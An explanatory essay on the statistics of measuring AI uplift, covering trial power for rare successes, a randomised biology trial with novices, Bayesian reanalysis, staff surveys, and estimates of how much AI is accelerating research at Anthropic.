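A quiz gives every participant a score, so Anthropic's experiment with programmers could detect a large loss of skill with only 52 people. But many decisions about AI safety depend on tasks that almost nobody completes. For example, a developer may need to know whether its model lets novices do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, which very few of them could do before. If 5 novices in 100 succeed without AI and 10 in 100 succeed with it, AI has doubled the number of novices who can do the work. However, a trial with 100 people in each group would produce only about 15 successes in total, and chance could easily hide the difference.

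### How many people a trial needs

Researchers call a result *statistically significant* at the usual threshold of 0.05 if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. *Power* is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result when AI does have an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five risk of missing a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

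n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z_α depends on the threshold (1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005), and z_β depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). The part in square brackets reflects how much results vary by chance.

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the square brackets contain 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)² gives about 430 people per group. At the 0.005 threshold, the trial needs about 730 per group. Rarer successes make it much bigger:

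| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group (0.05) | People per group (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 55 | 93 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |

The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but with 430 people per group it would cut the power from 80% to about 50%. If missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, it makes more sense to spend the extra money on power. About 715 people per group would give 95% power at the usual threshold. Most uplift studies are far smaller. A trial with 110 people, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about 17% of the time.

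### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10%, and 20 teams each run a trial with 76 people per group. Each trial has a power of about 22%, so probably only four or five teams will get a significant result. The rest will report no significant difference, even though AI has the same effect in every trial. A non-significant result means that chance alone could explain the data, but AI may still have had an effect.

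The few significant results will also exaggerate the effect. If four people succeed without AI, at least 13 have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant on the usual test for small counts. That is more than three times as many, so a team that detects the true doubling will overstate it.

A developer who wants to claim that uplift is low should therefore decide beforehand what rise would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Failing to find uplift is not enough. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points takes about 235 people per group, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% risk of error.

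### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind had far fewer people, at 153. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which was run by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the stages separate.

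The control group had internet access with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, though a fivefold increase looks very unlikely.

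From pilot work, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, which called for about 75 people per group. Only 6.6% actually succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4%.

Asking experts to predict the results would not have fixed the plan. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to do so. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record gave 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. A larger pilot with novices would be a safer basis for choosing the sample size than forecasts.

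AI looked more useful on the task of growing cells. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value for the difference in success was 0.059, but this was from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would give about 0.1.

Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. However, leaving people out after random assignment can bias the comparison. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still give at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

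### Scoring the steps along the way

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, but many more completed part of them. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model of participants' progress estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

That is encouraging evidence of some uplift, but weaker than a score of 21 to 1 suggests. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so one capable person can add to the AI group's lead at several steps. Completing more steps also matters only if it eventually leads to more people finishing the task.

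A study that scores each stage of a task, instead of only final success, can need far fewer participants if everyone attempts every stage. Suppose a project has four stages, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 50% to 60%. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all four rises from 6% to 13%. Detecting that rise takes about 300 people per group, while comparing the average number of stages passed takes about 96. If people who pass one stage tend to pass the others, with a correlation of 0.3 between stages, comparing averages takes about 180 per group.

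To let everyone attempt the third stage, however, researchers have to give a working sample to people who failed the second. The trial then measures skill at each stage but not the difficulty of building on one's own earlier mistakes, which anyone doing the whole project would face.

Researchers can also score a step wrongly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the Active Site trial by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. One of the trial's tasks began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which seemed to show that most people failed at the hands-on work.

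But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on stage was therefore up to 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice about which to use, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The new figures don't change the trial's estimate of uplift, but they make it a poorer guide to what a current model would do. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could raise the success rate even if people's manual skills don't improve.

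### A case against significance tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies like these should not aim for statistical significance. The researchers ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each employee could make two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria.

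On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product. Experts had helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

With five people per group, a difference is significant only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other. The first-attempt gap of 40 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −16 to +73, so the pilot provides little information about the size of the effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal tests to make sense. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they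 use the AI. A success rate would not have revealed, for instance, that in early sessions a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

They are right that a statistical test on ten people can't be conclusive, and such observations are useful for designing safeguards. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, and random assignment is designed to deal with it. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether AI makes success more likely, which a list of mistakes doesn't show. Reporting the estimate with its interval keeps the comparison without reducing it to "significant" or "not significant".

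Their rule for choosing a sample size is also too lenient. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the rule gives a minimum of 100 people in the AI group, which is meant to let the study pick up successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 people, and estimating how much AI contributed would take many more.

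### Bayesian estimates

*Bayesian* methods start with a stated belief about the effect, called a *prior*, and update it with the data. They can give the probability that the success rate exceeds some worrying level, which a p-value can't.

Suppose a researcher expects about 10% of novices to succeed with AI, and is as confident as if she had already seen 2 successes among 20 people. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks. Combined, that makes 6 successes among 97 people, so her new estimate is 6.2%, with about a 7% probability that the true rate is above 10%. A colleague also expected 10%, but with the confidence of having seen 20 successes among 200 people. After the same trial, he has 24 successes among 277 people, so his estimate is 8.7%, with about a 21% probability that the true rate is above 10%. Their results differ only because his prior was stronger.

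Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate version that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people:

| Estimate | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, Bayesian | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task, Bayesian | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The Bayesian estimate for the core tasks is above 1, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with AI. Nine successes are very little evidence by themselves, so the estimate depends heavily on the other results, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The model gives a 78% probability that AI helped with the core tasks and an 86% probability that it would help with a similar new task.

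This is a sensible use of limited data if AI affects the tasks in similar ways. That is doubtful here, because the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in choosing materials for another task. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The figure of 1.42 is a reasonable best guess for models from mid-2025, but I would trust it less than the same figure from a trial with 400 people in each group. Researchers who use Bayesian estimates should publish the results for several priors, including a sceptic's and a worried person's, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the prior.

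### Larger samples, pooling and different tasks

Recruiting more people is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive. METR (2026), written by a co-author of the Active Site trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people per group would cost about $10.7 million, though probably less because many costs are fixed. The co-author considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Four new leading models also came out during the trial.

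Several laboratories could share the work. Five trials with 86 people per group would be about as informative as one trial with 430 per group, provided they used the same tasks, models and rules. Pooling helps less if the true uplift differs between trials. If it varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of five trials would have a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many people each trial recruited.

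Pooling very different studies can also give an average that applies to none of them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices answer biology questions and solve problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study used several of the same models as the Active Site trial, so newer AI can't explain the much larger gain. A more likely reason is that its participants did no hands-on work. Averaging the two results would hide this evidence that AI helps novices less with hands-on work than with tasks on a computer.

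Researchers can also change how hard the task is. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and 10% succeed with it, about 80 people per group are enough to detect the difference. But if nobody succeeds with AI either, 80 failures only show that the success rate with AI is probably below about 4%. If a hazardous task has millions of potential users, a rate below 4% could still mean that many people succeed.

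An easier task produces more successes but may be a weaker measure of the danger. It also may not greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Detecting the 13.5-point gain in growing cells, for example, would have taken about 200 people per group, more than twice what the trial had. Lowering the pass mark has a similar effect to choosing an easier task. Active Site did this for one task because it had supplied too little material for people to reach the original mark. It made the change after the trial but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so the researchers couldn't pick a mark that favoured one group.

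### Thresholds in developers' safety rules

AI developers usually have to decide on safeguards without a large trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to that decision, and earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people. Adding protections on such weak evidence is defensible, but it would be much harder to defend removing them because of a non-significant result from ten people.

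Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model crosses this threshold, so the company treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. A model crosses the upper one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon.

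One study offered as evidence on replacing specialists was a planning exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. The biologists were plant disease specialists in two teams and general microbiologists in the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

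With five teams, no result could have been significant at the 0.05 threshold. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance 10% of the time. Finding no difference looks worrying here because it suggests that AI can make up for missing expertise, whereas in an ordinary uplift trial it looks reassuring. Five teams are too few to support either conclusion. All five also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift over working without it. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model, but people have misjudged how much AI helps them before.

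Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the upper threshold, mainly because expert testers found it lacked original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. The biology experts gave its uplift a median score of 2 out of 4. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable, and the company admits some uncertainty about it, but it depends on the opinions of a small panel. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that are not at the frontier.

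The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. This could work for a model hosted by its developer, who can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### From paid novices to real attackers

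Even in a trial with thousands of people, the participants' circumstances would differ from an attacker's. Some features of the Active Site trial made success easier than it would be in real life. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, the materials they needed and models with no safety filters, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. Other features made success harder. Participants had only eight weeks, while an attacker might spend years on the project, and they could not ask other people for help. They were also often inexperienced with AI, and about 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture to it.

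These differences affect the success rate in both groups, so they can change uplift by different amounts or even in different directions. More time might help people with only the internet catch up, or it might help those with AI learn to use it well. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that making tasks realistic enough was among the biggest challenges in their study. In biology, researchers also can't test the most realistic version of the task, because it would be dangerous.

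A trial also fixes the number of people who try. Active Site recruited and paid everyone, but in the real world

expected successes = number of people who try × their success rate.

If ten people try and each has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.5. If AI makes the work look manageable and 30 people try, the expected number rises to 1.5, even with the same chance of success. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks, which is a small hint that this could happen. But they were paid students starting a safe exercise, so their behavior is very weak evidence about who would attempt an attack.

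Trained scientists may be more worrying users than novices. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. People with training start from a higher success rate and are better at spotting bad advice, so a trial with novices could miss a more important gain among experts. A trial with experts would be harder to run, since there are fewer to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

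Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate how the trial's results would change real-world risk. Before learning the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median was 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the original estimate. It makes sense that risk would rise less than laboratory success, because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help from AI. But nobody has measured how laboratory success translates into outbreaks, so the forecasters' figures are informed guesses.

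## Estimating gains without a trial

A trial may be too slow or too expensive, or people may refuse to work without AI. METR suggests trials may become even more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Some effects are too large to test this way. For example, an AI company is unlikely to make half its researchers work without AI for a year to find out how much sooner the other half can train a better model.

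Instead of running a trial, researchers can use surveys, chat transcripts or records of people's work. These are quicker and cheaper but have no comparison group, so researchers need another way to estimate what people would have done without AI. Survey respondents guess, a language model can make an estimate from transcripts, and work records can show what people did before they had AI.

### A survey of technical workers

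Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people about how much AI had changed their work. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found most of them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, though its staff and their contacts replied at a much higher rate. About 70% of participants received payment, $200 on average. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the sample probably overrepresents AI enthusiasts.

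METR asked people to estimate the value uplift from AI in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The median estimates of value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times when METR asked about speed.

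METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, and was surprised the gap wasn't larger. One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

METR asked about the same thing in several ways, so it could check whether people's answers were consistent. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. The two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but it wasn't clearly higher. Still, people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to the others.

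METR also scored each response for signs of carelessness, such as claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and dropped the worst 10 of 359. About two-thirds of respondents showed at least one such sign, but METR found that a stricter or looser cut-off would not change most of its main results.

Consistent self-reports can still be inaccurate. The developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.49. If the survey's respondents overstated their gains by the same factor, the true gain in value would be between 0.94 and 1.34 times. That correction is probably too large, since the tools and people's experience with them have improved. But METR knows of no other study that compared beliefs about AI with measured effects in the same people, so there is little basis for a better correction.

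METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual exaggeration, or overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described results that didn't match what METR knew of AI agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

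Another way to test such claims is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it for that month. METR considers this broadly consistent with the other answers but weak evidence, because employees may not be willing to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employers, and because a language model guessed the respondents' salaries. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people will lose access for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

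Anthropic has run similar surveys of its own staff. In March 2026, it asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on because AI made it easy. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still include such work. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

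Two earlier Anthropic surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the work than the people doing it. This is sensible, but someone still needs to test whether managers' estimates are more accurate.

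### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Chat transcripts show what people asked an AI to do, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used conversations with Claude to estimate its effect on the whole economy. As METR describes their method, they first matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. People regularly used Claude for tasks that accounted for about 11% of work, weighted by wages. A language model then estimated how long the work in each conversation would have taken with and without Claude. The average saving was 80%, which makes people five times as fast. Finally, they calculated

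gain in output ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177,

which METR gives as roughly 17%.

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a result in economics. If workers get 1% better at a task that makes up 11% of the economy, total output rises by about 0.11%. Becoming five times as fast takes about 160 successive 1% improvements, and 160 × 0.11% is about 18%. This assumes the task's share of the economy stays at 11%, which means people do much more of it as it gets faster. If people instead did the same amount of each task, Claude would save 80% of 11% of their time, or 8.8%. Using that time for more of the same work would raise output by about 10%.

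The result also depends on the model's time estimates, because nobody timed people doing these tasks with and without Claude. If the true saving were 50%, the formula would give 7.6%. Transcripts omit anything that happens outside the chat, such as an hour spent checking the answer.

METR thinks that 17% is probably too high, because the conversations may not represent the wider groups of tasks they belong to. For example, one O*NET task covers preparing invoices, reports, memos and other documents. A secretary might spend ten hours a week on all of these, two of them on memos whose source material is ready. Suppose Claude makes those memos five times as fast to write but doesn't help with the rest. That saves 1.6 of the ten hours, so the secretary is about 1.2 times as fast at the whole group, not five times. If every group of tasks were like this, the gain in output would be about 2%.

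The secretary may also start writing more of these memos because they are now quick to write. The memos could still take up ten hours a week, and every conversation about them would show a fivefold speed-up, even if the extra ones were worth very little. The transcripts would not show how little the extra memos were worth. People also tend to use Claude where it helps them most, a problem that METR says the original article acknowledges.

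Relying on O*NET can bias estimates downward, because it describes jobs as they were before AI, and uplift on old tasks usually understates value uplift. METR still thinks an overestimate is more likely. Researchers could check by asking workers about tasks chosen at random from their whole week, including those they did without AI.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Work records show what people produced, so they don't rely on memory or guesses about time. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the true gain.

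Kwa started with a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β (beta) is the share of research time that went on coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is the same square-root rule that METR used for its engineer who wrote documents and pull requests.

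Code written with AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks in both conditions wrote about 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives the equivalent of about 4.4 times as much code written without AI, and the square root of that is about 2.1. Using the ends of the interval instead gives 2.6 and 1.8. Kwa, who also assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, gets a corrected estimate of 1.84 to 2.08.

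| Assumptions | Researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Eight times the code, coding was half of research time | 2.8 times |
| Eight times the code, coding was 30% of research time | 1.9 times |
| Eight times the code, coding was 70% of research time | 4.3 times |
| Coding was half, AI's code is 1.83 times as long | 2.1 times |
| Coding was half, only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 times |
| Eight times the code, coding was half, other work is 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 times |

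The row with 2.5 times as much useful code is based on an objection from Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's developer trials. Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might be worth very little. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

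How easily code can replace other research work has little effect on the estimated gain in output. If code is a poor replacement, researchers might cut their coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in about a third of the time, they would have to code 23 times as fast. With much more time for other work, their total output would be 2.75 times as high. If code is a good replacement, they might spend 83% of their time on it. They would then need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and their output would be 2.91 times as high. With 4.4 times as much code instead of eight, output would be about 2.2 times as high in the first case and 2.0 times as high in the second.

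All these figures assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way helps the research most. If they write code because it has become more fun, the amount of code is a poor guide to its value. One reason to worry is that the square-root formula would predict 2.9 times the output for the GitHub developers whose agents worked alongside them, but their releases rose by only 20%. Releases are a crude measure of value, and Anthropic's staff may waste less effort than the average GitHub user. But Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, so some of its extra code may not speed up research much.

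Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone have raised researchers' output by about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. Correcting for longer code lowers the figure to 2.1, and the evidence from GitHub suggests that it could be lower still. On the other hand, Kwa's main calculation doesn't count AI's help with anything except code.

### Why a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers

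Even if AI doubles researchers' output, an AI lab won't necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Researchers need computing power, or *compute*, to test their ideas. If they design twice as many experiments but have the same number of chips, many will have to wait.

To distinguish the two quantities, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a 4x "serial labor acceleration", which means that AI is as useful to a company as having its staff do everything, including meetings, at four times their normal speed. This is worth more than having four times as many staff, who would have to coordinate.

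Kwa converts a researcher's speed-up into a laboratory's with a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

research pace = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

With no extra compute, a researcher speed-up of 2.1 multiplies the laboratory's pace by 1.5, a speed-up of 2.8 multiplies it by 1.77, and doubling it takes a speed-up of about 3.5. The exponents are only estimates, but they cast doubt on the staff survey. If Anthropic's researchers really had been four times as fast in March 2026, the company's pace should have more than doubled, but in April Anthropic said it was "well short" of that. Redwood Research also thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

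More compute can also speed up a laboratory, even if its researchers get no help from AI and work exactly as before. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by this formula raises the total input to research by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed estimate for a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

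METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
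|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Access to unreleased models also made a difference. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, the estimate had been about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

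If AI has doubled a laboratory's pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026) calculates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10 times because good ideas get harder to find. This is far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa's figure dates from months earlier and covers only coding. Cotra's estimate depends on METR being right about both the pace and AI's part in it.

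### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

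A before-and-after comparison of one company can't rule out other changes that happened at the same time. One possibility appears in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist started on LessWrong in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may have had the same cause, with a delay. This would explain the timing well, and the public evidence can't exclude it.

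Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. A laboratory uses training compute to build its final models, but it also needs compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this additional compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

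With Greenblatt's exponents, if researchers' work and experimental compute grow by the same factor, the work contributes 55% of the resulting growth and the compute 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44% as AI's share. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the compute's contribution too. Whether AI's share is 80% or 44% depends on the purpose of the estimate. The lower figure is better for predicting the effect of a government limit on research compute, because it shows how much of the acceleration would remain.

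### Evidence that only METR could see

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe important intermediate measures, its estimates of progress in methods, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

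METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division.

These gaps matter because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at which AI has plausibly doubled the company's pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of 2. Its private estimate was just under 2, though the company added that the effect might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the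 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 with such wide uncertainty can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Publishing the range would be more informative than saying whether the company has crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. People outside the company would learn more from these evaluators if Anthropic agreed beforehand which figures it would always allow them to publish.

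## Writing a common standard

Agreeing beforehand which figures to publish would help readers of any uplift study, not just METR's work at Anthropic. Several bodies have already written rules for testing AI that researchers could build on, but most of these rules cover either clinical trials or tests of AI systems alone. The most detailed guidelines for uplift studies date from May 2026 and still need testing.

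### Rules that already exist

Medicine has the most settled rules. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, and SPIRIT is a similar checklist for the plan researchers write before a trial. In 2020, researchers extended both to trials of AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. SPIRIT-AI covers the AI's intended use, the data it will receive, its interface, and what the researchers will do if the model changes.

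These checklists are better suited to software that reads hospital scans than to chatbots. The May 2026 framework lists model versions and human-AI interaction among the gaps in existing rules, although it also says that CONSORT-AI has items on both. The more serious gaps are probably AI literacy and contamination.

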